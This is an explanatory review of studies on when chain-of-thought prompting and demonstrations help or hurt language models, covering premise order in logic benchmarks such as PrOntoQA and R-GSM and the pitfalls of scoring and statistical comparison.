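The clearest result came from a task in which the model learned labels for ten vehicles. One feature agreed with the correct label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. The model guessed each label, received feedback, and repeated the list until it got every label right, for up to 15 rounds. Earlier guesses and feedback stayed in the prompt, so after one round the model could have looked up every answer. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned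 first. When it reasoned first, its score levelled off at about eight out of ten. Liu and colleagues think the reasoning led it to rely on the rule that works 80% of the time instead of the answers already in the prompt.

They also tested three tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people for reasons that should not apply to models, such as limited working memory. Their 2024 preprint reported no negative effects on these tasks, but its figures included some losses. When judging whether two statements contradict each other, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of problems, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. When choosing the best of four apartments from long descriptions, three models mostly improved, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell sharply because it often failed to state a choice. The version Liu and colleagues published in 2025 describes the effects on these three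 tasks as mixed. Human results are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to where steps might do harm.

### Models that already write steps

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much asking a model to reason in steps still changed its accuracy. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and ran every question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer without explanation or thinking, and another said "Think step by step."

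Chain-of-thought prompting generally raised average accuracy among five models without built-in reasoning. The largest gains were 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. On a stricter measure, which counted only questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times, Sonnet still improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o hardly changed. The other models got significantly worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro down by 17.2%.

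Chain-of-thought prompting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to get some questions right every time. Suppose that with a direct prompt, a model always gets an easy question right and gets a hard one right 20% of the time. With chain-of-thought prompting, it gets the easy one right 96% of the time and the hard one 60%. Its average rises from 60% to 78%, but the chance of 25 correct answers in a row on the easy question falls from 1 to 0.96²⁵, or about 0.36. Anyone who needs the same correct answer every time might prefer the direct prompt.

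Asking reasoning models to think step by step changed their average accuracy only slightly. It rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also lost 13.1% on the strictest measure. Responses took 20 to 80% longer, an increase of about 10 to 20 seconds. These figures show that asking for reasoning adds little when a model has already been trained to reason by default, not that the reasoning itself is useless.

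Worked examples can now lower accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The last two columns of the table give the best result the team found with one to sixteen demonstrations.

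| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Demonstrations from the dataset | Demonstrations written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral's score fell by almost 10 points when the demonstrations were solutions written by people, and nearly all of the loss disappeared when they were its own solutions. Pushkin and colleagues think demonstrations distract a model that can already reason, because it has to imitate an unfamiliar style and format while solving the problem. Adding instructions about answer format to the same four demonstrations lowered Qwen's score from 87.6% to 82.8%, which fits this explanation.

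Llama, the model with the least training in reasoning, still gained a lot from any kind of prompting. In one sample it first gave a wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct 15 in its working, then went back to 16 at the end. Asking for steps makes such a premature answer less likely. Pushkin and colleagues expect even the simple instruction to hinder models as they improve. But it helped all three models they tested, and three small models on one benchmark are limited evidence for a forecast.

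*TEMPER*, which tested a wider range of models, supports the finding about demonstrations. Twelve open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight worked examples and 80.9% when asked for steps without examples. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered the performance of every one. Ordinary demonstrations made little difference to instruction-tuned models and helped most when a model had no earlier training suited to the task.

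Base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, still depend on demonstrations. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on one such model, found that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally improved scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The model's developers removed the demonstrations for harder problems because they can limit how long a model reasons. Some base models still did well without them, but others, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse.

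Many recent models have a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison than changing the prompt's wording. *SyntaxBench* (2026) made this comparison on tasks that involve the individual characters of a string. With one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. The study also reports scores above 99% on two tasks for a version of DeepSeek-R1 that always reasons, but without a non-reasoning version for comparison, these scores don't show what the reasoning contributed.

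On commonsense puzzles, *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped when the answer depended on someone's social intentions but hurt on some trick questions about physics or the scope of a word. The paper attributes the harm to models sometimes getting such questions right at first, then changing their answer after further reasoning.

Longer reasoning often goes with wrong answers, though this could be because models write more when a question is hard. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found this pattern in questions about what other people believe. It also found that capping the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that some of the extra text was harmful. A January survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then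 declines.

### The missing baseline and the scoring of answers

All these comparisons need a condition in which the model writes no steps, and this has become hard to produce. The problem goes back to the first ChatGPT models. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested them on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and found that they wrote out their reasoning without being asked. To stop them, the experimenters had to ask for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. The models still solved most of the puzzles, though fewer than when they wrote out their reasoning.

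Sprague and colleagues checked where the answer appeared in the output, to make sure that direct prompts produced it early. Meincke and colleagues added a condition with no instruction about reasoning or format, and most models wrote a short chain of thought anyway. They found that asking these models for steps had little effect. The large gains in their study came from comparing prompts that asked for steps with prompts that explicitly banned them. That comparison measures how much the steps help, but few users would ban them, so it overstates what users would gain by adding "Think step by step" to an ordinary question.

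An instruction to answer directly may not be enough, since the January survey cites cases in which reasoning models kept reasoning after receiving one. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a September study, told models to reply with one item from a list and no explanation, limited the response to 16 tokens, and turned off built-in reasoning for GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3.7-Plus. It used the "low" setting for Gemini-3.8-Flash, so that model may still have reasoned a little. Under these restrictions, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% at predicting positions in a graph when it had 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations without steps can therefore help a strong model a great deal even when it cannot write out its reasoning.

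Scores also depend on how a program finds the answer in the model's output. Kojima and colleagues reported 12.7% for the direct prompt on StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. Random guessing would get about half right, so most of the errors must have come from responses without a usable answer. When they changed the closing phrase to a plain "The answer is", the score rose to 54.3%. Zero-shot chain of thought scored 52.3% with that phrase, so its 42-point gain over the direct prompt became a 2-point loss. The same change cut the gain on the coin task from 79 points to 34 but hardly affected the mathematics results.

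In an earlier report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in prompting and evaluation could dramatically alter a model's results. In an extreme case, Pushkin and colleagues scored the same Qwen solutions in two ways. One used a simple rule that looked for the answer after the four hash marks GSM8K uses, and the other used a follow-up prompt that asked the model for its final number. With one demonstration, accuracy was 3.0% under the rule and 86.9% with the follow-up prompt, because 96.5% of the outputs lacked the expected format. With sixteen demonstrations, the figures were 81.1% and 84.5%. The extra demonstrations taught the model to write the hash marks, but its arithmetic got slightly worse, so the rule's scores alone would wrongly suggest a large improvement.

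## Logic tests that score the proof and reorder the premises

On a true-or-false question, a benchmark that scores only the answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound proof. With artificial logic puzzles, researchers can score the proof as well, because the program that generates a puzzle also generates its solution. They can also reorder the premises without changing what follows from them. Studies from 2022 to 2024 found that the best models usually wrote valid steps, but when several valid steps were available, they sometimes chose one that didn't lead to the conclusion. The models also did best when the premises came in the order the proof used them.

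### How PrOntoQA builds a problem

For each PrOntoQA problem, Saparov and He generate an ontology, a small set of classes and the relations between them. The classes form a single chain of three to ten, such as cat, carnivore, mammal and vertebrate, where each class belongs to the next. A class can also have a property, such as being warm-blooded. The generator picks a starting class at random, puts a named individual in it ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the chain one hop at a time. It stops after the required number of hops, at either a class or a property, and uses the statement it has reached as the query. Half the time it uses the negation instead, so "true" and "false" are equally common answers. Simple sentence templates turn the ontology into premises and the hops into a written proof. Only one route leads from the starting fact to the query, so each problem has one correct proof.

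The generator then adds a distractor that blocks the word-matching shortcut. It creates a class outside the chain, writes a rule giving that class the opposite of the property, and inserts the rule at a random position among the premises.

The problems come in three versions. Fictional ontologies use invented words such as "wumpus". True ontologies use real words in correct relations, taken from three hierarchies that Saparov and He wrote by hand. False ontologies use real words in random relations and can contain premises such as "All mammals are cats", which a model has to treat as true to solve the problem.

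### How a program marks each step

A parser can reverse the templates to turn each sentence of a model's response back into a logical formula. A second program then checks whether the formula follows from the premises and the earlier steps. To illustrate the possible verdicts, suppose the problem about Nell (a brimp, hence a tovel, hence a quandle, hence dorsy) also contains the rule "Every quandle is a zind".

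| Kind of step | Example |
|---|---|
| Canonical: one valid hop along the correct proof | from "Nell is a brimp" and "Every brimp is a tovel" to "Nell is a tovel" |
| Skipping: valid, but leaves out a step in between | from "Nell is a brimp" straight to "Nell is a quandle" |
| Broadly valid: relies on a form of deduction that the correct proof doesn't use | joining two rules into "Every brimp is a quandle" |
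| Misleading: valid, but leaves the correct proof | from "Nell is a quandle" to "Nell is a zind" |
| Invalid: does not follow | "Every tovel is a brimp" |

These classes can overlap, since a step can skip a hop and also lead away from the query.

A proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if other sentences in the response are invalid. Saparov and He used four measures that differ in which steps they accept. The strictest accepts only canonical steps, two others also accept either broadly valid steps or steps that skip intermediate ones, and the most lenient accepts all three kinds. Answer accuracy tracked the most lenient measure best and the strictest poorly. They concluded that the strictest measure may underestimate a model's reasoning, and that answer accuracy is a fair measure of it.

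This argument is partly circular, because it uses the agreement between the lenient measure and the answers to justify both. The comparison also uses averages over whole experimental settings, which can rise and fall together even if some right answers come with wrong proofs.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Each prompt contained eight solved problems from the same generator, followed by one for the model to solve. Saparov and He ran 400 problems in each of 48 settings, so the margin of error was at most about five percentage points. Eighteen settings tested the largest InstructGPT model on proofs of one, three and five hops, with two premise orders and all three kinds of ontology. The other thirty tested five smaller or older models on one-hop and three-hop proofs. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance.

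In its five-hop proofs about fictional classes, about 93% of the steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. A full five-hop proof has eleven sentences, so if invalid steps occurred at random, about half of all such proofs would contain at least one. To find what caused the failures, Saparov and He looked at where each failed proof first departed from canonical steps. By far the most common first departure was a misleading step, which was valid but led away from the query. In smaller models, it was more often an invalid step or a skipped one.

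One of their examples shows how a wrong turn can produce invalid steps later. In the problem, Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT made four correct hops and established that Alex is a dumpus. It next needed the rule that no dumpus is hot, but it used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses and continued to numpuses, the last class in the chain. No rule leads any further, so the model made one up, "Numpuses are jompuses", which took it back to the bottom of the chain. It then climbed to zumpuses again, noted that zumpuses are feisty, and answered "True", although the correct answer was "False".

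The model sometimes recovered from a wrong turn, but the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 five-hop problems, in a setting where the model's usual score for valid proofs was 54.5%. Sampling 40 proofs per problem and choosing the one with the highest overall probability under the model gave 56%. Using demonstrations in which the reasoning takes a wrong turn and comes back gave 55%. Neither result differed significantly from the usual score. On problems it got wrong, the model assigned a higher overall probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so sampling more proofs was unlikely to help.

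With true ontologies, the model was much more accurate than with invented words, and its accuracy did not fall between three and five hops. Saparov and He think it used its knowledge of the world to skip hops. With false ontologies, it did slightly worse than with invented words. A logic test about familiar things can therefore overstate how well a model follows the rules it is given.

PrOntoQA covers only one form of inference, modus ponens, in proofs of at most five hops. Saparov and other colleagues extended it in 2023 with PrOntoQA-OOD. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), which tests a range of small models on it, the newer dataset has a complete set of deduction rules and includes proofs that combine them. One rule is proof by contradiction, where the reasoner assumes the opposite of the claim and derives something impossible. Choosing the steps is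 harder here than in the Nell problem because the reasoner must introduce an assumption that is not in the premises. The prompts are also longer. Eight demonstrations of proof by contradiction did not fit into the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can read, so the 2025 study gave GPT-2 models only three.

### Premises in the reverse order of the proof

Saparov and He listed the premises either in the order the proof uses them or in reverse. InstructGPT handled one-hop and three-hop problems well, but premise order mattered more as the proofs grew longer. They reported that accuracy fell to chance on five-hop problems with the premises reversed.

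In this setting with fictional classes, the model still gave valid proofs for about half of the statements, the 54.5% mentioned above. That score is near chance for true-or-false answers, but guessing would almost never produce a valid five-hop proof. The experiment doesn't show whether reverse order is especially hard or whether any departure from the order of the proof would lower the score as much.

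Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of orders. In their problems, a person called Alice has some made-up attributes, and rules such as "If fum, then wozz" let the model derive others. A rule can have up to three conditions. They wrote 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. Each problem appeared in five rule orders, and each order appeared with 0, 5 and 10 distracting rules, which makes 27,000 variants.

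The prompts contained no demonstrations, but they told the model to say at each step whether it was using a fact or a rule. The statement in the query was always provable, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can recognise that a statement does not follow. A model that always answered "true" would also get every answer right, so Chen and colleagues gave credit only for completely valid proofs.

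To grade the orders, they used Kendall's tau, which compares two lists by looking at every pair of items. If C pairs are in the same order in both lists and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A proof that uses four rules in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 has six pairs of rules. If the problem lists the rules as 2, 4, 1, 3, three pairs keep their order (2 before 4, 2 before 3, and 1 before 3) and three are reversed (2 before 1, 4 before 1, and 4 before 3).

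| Order in the problem | Pairs in proof order | Pairs reversed | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 |

The next table gives the percentage of fully valid proofs on problems with 12 rules and no distracting rules.

| Model | Proof order (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Reverse (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
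| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best with the premises in proof order, but the worst order differed between models. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from that of the proof. GPT-4-turbo did worst at τ = 0.5, where most pairs were still in proof order, and about as well in full reverse as at τ = −0.5. A reversal is therefore not always harder than a shuffle, which Saparov and He could not have shown with the two orders they tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that reverse order suits a proof that works backward from the query.

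Proof length greatly affected GPT-4-turbo's scores. With four to six rules, it scored at least 98% in every order. Adding distracting rules lowered its scores on long proofs further. With 12 relevant rules and 10 distracting ones, it produced valid proofs for 57.5% of problems when the rules were in proof order and 33.0% at τ = 0.5.

The order of the relevant rules affected PaLM 2-L's accuracy much more than their position in the prompt. Chen and colleagues placed these rules together at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. On problems with 12 relevant and 10 distracting rules, the model scored between 35.0% and 36.5% with the relevant rules in proof order and 16% or 17% with them in reverse, wherever they were placed. Models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, but that is unlikely to explain these results, because position made little difference and the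 prompts were no more than 300 tokens long.

### Why models invent facts

In most conditions, the models' most common mistake was using a fact they had neither been given nor proved. On the 12-rule problems, PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of its responses when the premises were in proof order and in 30.0% when they were in reverse order. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 1.5% to 12.5%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to use rules in the order in which they appear. Suppose the Nell problem starts with "Every quandle is dorsy". To use this rule right away, a model needs Nell to be a quandle, which it has not shown yet. It may write "Nell is a quandle" anyway and continue. In this example the invented fact is true, since it follows from the later premises, but the proof is invalid because it assumes the fact instead of deriving it.

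Mistakes like this can leave the final answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues counted separately how often a model wrongly said that the conclusion could not be proved. On the 12-rule problems in reverse order, GPT-4-turbo never did so, but 16% of its proofs were faulty. PaLM 2-L did so in 1% of cases, and 42.5% of its proofs were faulty. Since every statement was provable, scoring only the answers would have shown hardly any effect of reverse order on these two models. The weaker models wrongly declared the conclusion unprovable more often. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 24.5% of cases in proof order and in about half of them when the rules were shuffled.

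People also prefer premises in an order that lets them draw a conclusion from each one as they read it. However, Chen and colleagues cite a psychological experiment in which the order of a rule and a fact had no significant effect on modus ponens, the only inference that Chen's problems require. The order did affect modus tollens, which goes from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P".

Chen and colleagues leave open whether the models' preference comes from generating text left to right, from the training objective or from the training data. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) trained models on logically equivalent orderings of the same problems. This improved their reasoning, according to Tao (2026) in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*. The preference may therefore come partly from the training data, but a general improvement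 in reasoning is not enough to show this.

A model can also handle premises in different orders while still registering the order. Tao gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for results such as G(F(3)), presenting each of 100 problems in 50 orders. Tao averaged each model's internal activity while it read the prompt, then measured how far apart the averages for different orders were, relative to the variation among problems in the same order. The more accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations from 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. These correlations do not show that keeping track of order improves accuracy. In the version with three-step problems, the correlation was no longer statistically significant once Tao allowed for model size.

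### Reordered word problems

Chen and colleagues also tested premise order on school mathematics. They took the GSM8K word problems with at least five sentences, kept the final sentence in place and reordered the others, with small edits for grammar. They checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. The resulting set, R-GSM, has 220 pairs of original and reordered problems.

| Model | Original | Reordered |
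|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 |

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses ten of them on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The reordered version doesn't mention the loss until just before the question. All four models solved the original and failed the reordered version. In the response that Chen and colleagues print, the model subtracts the ten lost bills at the end and gets 290 instead of 240. Mistakes about the order of events were the most common type they identified for GPT-4-turbo, accounting for 45% of the cases where it solved the original but not the reordered version.

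In a logic puzzle, the order of the rules carries no information, but readers of a story usually assume that events happened in the order the text mentions them. They have to notice the words "while getting home" to place the loss correctly in the sequence of events. Some of the drop on R-GSM may therefore come from problems that are harder for anyone to understand.

The bigger weakness is how Chen and colleagues chose the new orders. To speed up the work, they used a program that tried a problem's possible orders until one made a model fail. If that order kept the correct answer, they could base the rewritten problem on it. The benchmark therefore over-represents orders that cause failures, so the 9-point drop for GPT-4-turbo probably overstates the effect of a random reordering.

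Chen and colleagues also give results for only those problems that a model had solved in their original form. GPT-4-turbo solved 89.9% of these after reordering, and GPT-3.5-turbo solved 64.9%. This comparison is also biased, because scores that start at 100% can only fall, even if the differences are random. Combining the two sets of percentages shows that, out of 220 problems, GPT-4-turbo failed 21 after reordering that it had solved before, and solved 1 that it had failed. GPT-3.5-turbo newly failed 52 and newly solved 18, so the new order often helped that model.

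### Premise order in newer models

Premise order still affects at least some reasoning models, but later studies have not found that proof order is always best. These studies use different tasks from Chen and colleagues, and none compares proof order with other orders on a reasoning model's written proofs. It is therefore unknown how much of the original effect remains in current models.

In three studies from 2025, mostly of models without built-in reasoning, reordering the premises raised some scores and lowered others. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) shuffled the arguments in problems built from statements by several people. On a 100-point scale that corrects for guessing, GPT-4o's score rose by 8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 16. Part of GPT-4o's gain came from the mix of questions, which had more "no" than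 "yes" answers.

The best premise order can depend on both the model and whether the prompt includes demonstrations. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". In one type of problem, putting the premise about a specific case before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but made GPT-4 Turbo worse. For a simpler type of inference, models usually did better with the specific premise first when the prompt had no demonstrations, but often did better with the general premise first when it included them.

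*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used problems that tempt people into particular fallacies. Reversing the premises significantly reduced these fallacies in most of the models, as it often does in people. The original order encouraged a hasty conclusion.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reasoning models. Each problem is a list of conditions of the form "either Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team", and the model has to say whether all of them can hold at once. If it says they can, it must also give an arrangement that works. Es-sebbani and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B, on four families of such problems, comparing the order in which their generator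 wrote the conditions with a random order.

The difference was statistically significant in all four families. It was weakest in the family most like a proof, where the original order can follow the chain of implications that leads to a contradiction. Shuffling improved the results in another family, whose problems contain groups of conditions that make one person's team depend on another's. Es-sebbani and colleagues think a model is more likely to settle on a wrong structure too early when these conditions appear side by side.

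They also moved a single important condition within the list, but this made no significant difference. This may be because many of the models began their written reasoning by restating the problem as an unordered set of conditions before trying to simplify it. A model that writes a long chain of thought can in effect rearrange the premises for itself and so avoid the difficulty that Chen and colleagues described. The significant effects of shuffling show that this does not always work.

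Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found almost no effect of order in a different task. Their problems describe a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. However, this compared one random order with another, so it did not test whether proof order helps. The models also answered without writing out steps, with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. In addition, the question can be answered from one statement about the person at the front, wherever it appears in the list, because that person is never behind anyone.

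In another experiment, Jiang and Zhai varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before it answered. They used two versions of each problem. The second version put the statements in a new random order and reworded some of them, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". With lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 77.1% on the first version and 82.6% on the second. At high reasoning effort it scored 99.9% and 99.4%, so the changes made almost no difference.

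With 2,048 people, the gap returned. At high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% on the first version and 65.0% on the second. At this length, Jiang and Zhai also changed how they chose which statements to reword, so the drop could come from the length, the wording, the order or some combination.

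## Six prompts compared on the same logic problems, 2023 to 2025

McGinness and Baumgartner compared six prompts on the same type of logic problem, PrOntoQA, and published the results in three papers. *Steamroller Problems* covered three leading models from December 2023. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) added three models from August 2024 and concluded that progress in reasoning had stopped. In September 2025, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* added three reasoning models. It repeated that conclusion for the 2024 models but reported near-perfect scores for the newer ones.

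Prompt choice made a large difference for most of the older models and little for the newer ones. The papers provide weaker evidence on which direction of reasoning works best, because many responses did not follow the direction the prompt asked for.

### Problems and scoring

For each model and prompt, McGinness and Baumgartner used about 300 problems, 100 each with one, two and three hops. All had false ontologies and distractors. In one problem, the model must decide from seventeen statements, such as "Each sheep is a feline" and "Every feline is a snake", whether Alex is luminous. The proof requires only four of them: Alex is a sheep, sheep are felines, felines are snakes, and snakes are luminous. The other thirteen include "Every dog is not luminous", which would support the opposite answer if Alex were a dog.

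They chose this setting after a pilot with direct prompts. GPT-3.5 scored 99.4% with true ontologies, 90.2% with invented words and 68.6% with false ontologies. Adding distractors to the false ontologies lowered its score to 48.7%, no better than guessing. GPT-4's score fell from 97.4% to 83.3% with distractors. Without distractors, GPT-4 scored between 96% and 99% at every length from one to five hops, but with them its score fell as hops were added, from 94% at one hop to 85% at two and 71% at three.

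In the September 2025 paper, McGinness and Baumgartner took the last "True" or "False" in a response as its answer. A response with no clear answer, or one that called the question undecidable, counted as "false", which is right about half the time. They then reread the responses marked wrong, in case odd phrasing had hidden a right answer. They describe no similar check of responses marked right, so these corrections could only raise the scores.

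### The magic set prompt

Five of the six prompts were already applied to the Nell problem: direct, zero-shot, one-shot, bottom-up and top-down. The sixth uses the magic set transformation, which François Bancilhon and others introduced in 1985 for logic programs. It works backward from the query to find the rules that could matter, discards the rest, and then reasons forward from the facts.

Suppose the Nell problem also contains the rule "Every quandle is a zind". The backward pass starts with only "dorsy" on its list of sub-goals. Two rules concern "dorsy", one about quandles and one about skeffs, so the model adds "quandle" and "skeff". A rule leads from "tovel" to "quandle" and another from "brimp" to "tovel", so it adds "tovel" and "brimp" too. No rule leads to "brimp" or "skeff", so the list is complete. The zind rule leads to nothing on the list, so the model drops it. The forward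 pass then goes from "brimp" to "tovel", "quandle" and "dorsy".

Dropping the zind rule prevents the mistake that Saparov and He saw most often in InstructGPT, a valid step that leads away from the query. The skeff rule stays because it concerns "dorsy", but the forward pass never uses it. In the problem about Alex, only four of the fifteen rules would remain.

With so few rules, this saves little work. McGinness and Baumgartner point out that in automated theorem proving, the choice of strategy matters only above a certain problem size, and that this size is unknown for language models. Problems with at most three hops and about twenty statements are a poor test of strategies meant to shorten a large search. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for measuring how efficiently models reason when much of the information is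 irrelevant.

### Accuracy under the six prompts

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models and, in brackets, the average number of tokens each model wrote.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 47 (20) | 83 (2) | 73.3 (88) | 93.3 (300) | 94.3 (1,812) |
| Zero-shot | 65 (462) | 75 (123) | 86.3 (271) | 93 (430) | 95.7 (1,990) |
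| One-shot | 66 (443) | 94 (92) | 92 (206) | 93 (397) | 91.7 (1,790) |
| Bottom-up | 69 (542) | 95 (311) | 98.3 (423) | 95.3 (706) | 97 (2,025) |
| Top-down | 56 (581) | 98.7 (250) | 93.3 (386) | 95 (437) | 97 (2,180) |
| Magic set | 64 (366) | 94.3 (371) | 91 (445) | 94 (597) | not reported |

GPT-4 scored highest with the top-down prompt, but the one-shot prompt produced most of the gain, raising the score by 19 points over the zero-shot prompt, and took fewer tokens. With the three strategy prompts, GPT-4 scored 94% or above, but its answers were about three to four times as long as with the one-shot prompt. GPT-4o scored between 93% and 95.3% with every prompt. Llama 3.1, from the same year, scored 25 points higher with the bottom-up prompt than with the direct prompt. It also wrote much less than GPT-4o without a request for steps.

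The two other 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every completed bottom-up problem right, though o3 completed only 123 of them because of failed calls and resource limits. o3 also scored 100% with the one-shot prompt, but 96.7% with the direct prompt and 90.7% with the zero-shot one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with the direct prompt is uncertain because McGinness and Baumgartner report 98.7% in their main results and 89.7% in a later check, possibly because two digits were swapped. If the lower figure is correct, even this model gained about 10 points from a longer prompt.

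To test whether PrOntoQA had been in the models' training data, McGinness and Baumgartner later replaced all the class names, properties and personal names in the generator with new ones, for example "animal" with "angel". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 99.3% on the renamed problems under each of the four prompts they tried, so its high scores did not depend on familiar vocabulary.

### Which differences exceed sampling error

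*Steamroller Problems* gives each score an uncertainty, such as 83% ± 12 for GPT-4 with the direct prompt. The 12 is half the difference between GPT-4's best and worst scores across the three hop counts, 94% and 71%. It therefore mainly measures how much harder the longer problems were, and does not estimate how much the overall score would change with a new sample of 300 problems.

With the top-down prompt, the spread in GPT-4's accuracy across hop counts was only ± 0.5, so accuracy hardly changed between one hop and three. The direct prompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy only slightly on one-hop problems but a great deal on three-hop ones, as one would expect if written steps help mainly with work that must be done in sequence.

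To judge a gap between two prompts, one can treat each score as a proportion and compute the standard error of the difference:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems. If the prompts were equally good, a gap of more than about two standard errors would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

For GPT-3.5, the bottom-up prompt scored 69% on 291 problems and the top-down prompt 56% on 296. The 13-point gap is 3.3 times its standard error of 4.0 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The top-down score is indistinguishable from guessing by the strict standard that McGinness and Baumgartner adopted in 2025, under which random answers to 300 problems could score between about 41% and 59%.

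GPT-4's fall from 83% with the direct prompt to 75% with the zero-shot prompt is harder to judge. McGinness and Baumgartner called it not significant because the ranges around the two scores overlapped. By the formula above, the standard error is 3.3 points and the gap is 2.4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 2% of the time. However, six prompts make fifteen pairs for each model, and one gap of this size among fifteen would not be very surprising. A preliminary test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives some support for a real effect, since its score also fell, from 80% to 72%, when McGinness and Baumgartner asked for steps. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 improved by 18 and 13 points, so any harm was specific to certain models.

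GPT-4 made 4 mistakes with the top-down prompt and 15 with the bottom-up one, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. GPT-3.5 did better with the bottom-up prompt, so we can't conclude from these scores that either strategy is generally better.

Choosing the best wording adds a further bias. McGinness and Baumgartner tried between two and ten wordings of each prompt and kept the one with the highest accuracy. Some wordings score well by luck, so trying more of them tends to raise the best score. Suppose ten wordings each had a true accuracy of 69% and were tested on 300 problems. The best of the ten would score about 73% on average, while the best of two would score between 70% and 71%. A prompt with ten wordings could therefore gain 2 or 3 points over a prompt with two. McGinness and Baumgartner do not report how many wordings they tried for each prompt.

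The later models received the same prompts as the older ones, so a lucky choice of wording did not inflate the later models' scores. The wording may, however, suit the older models better.

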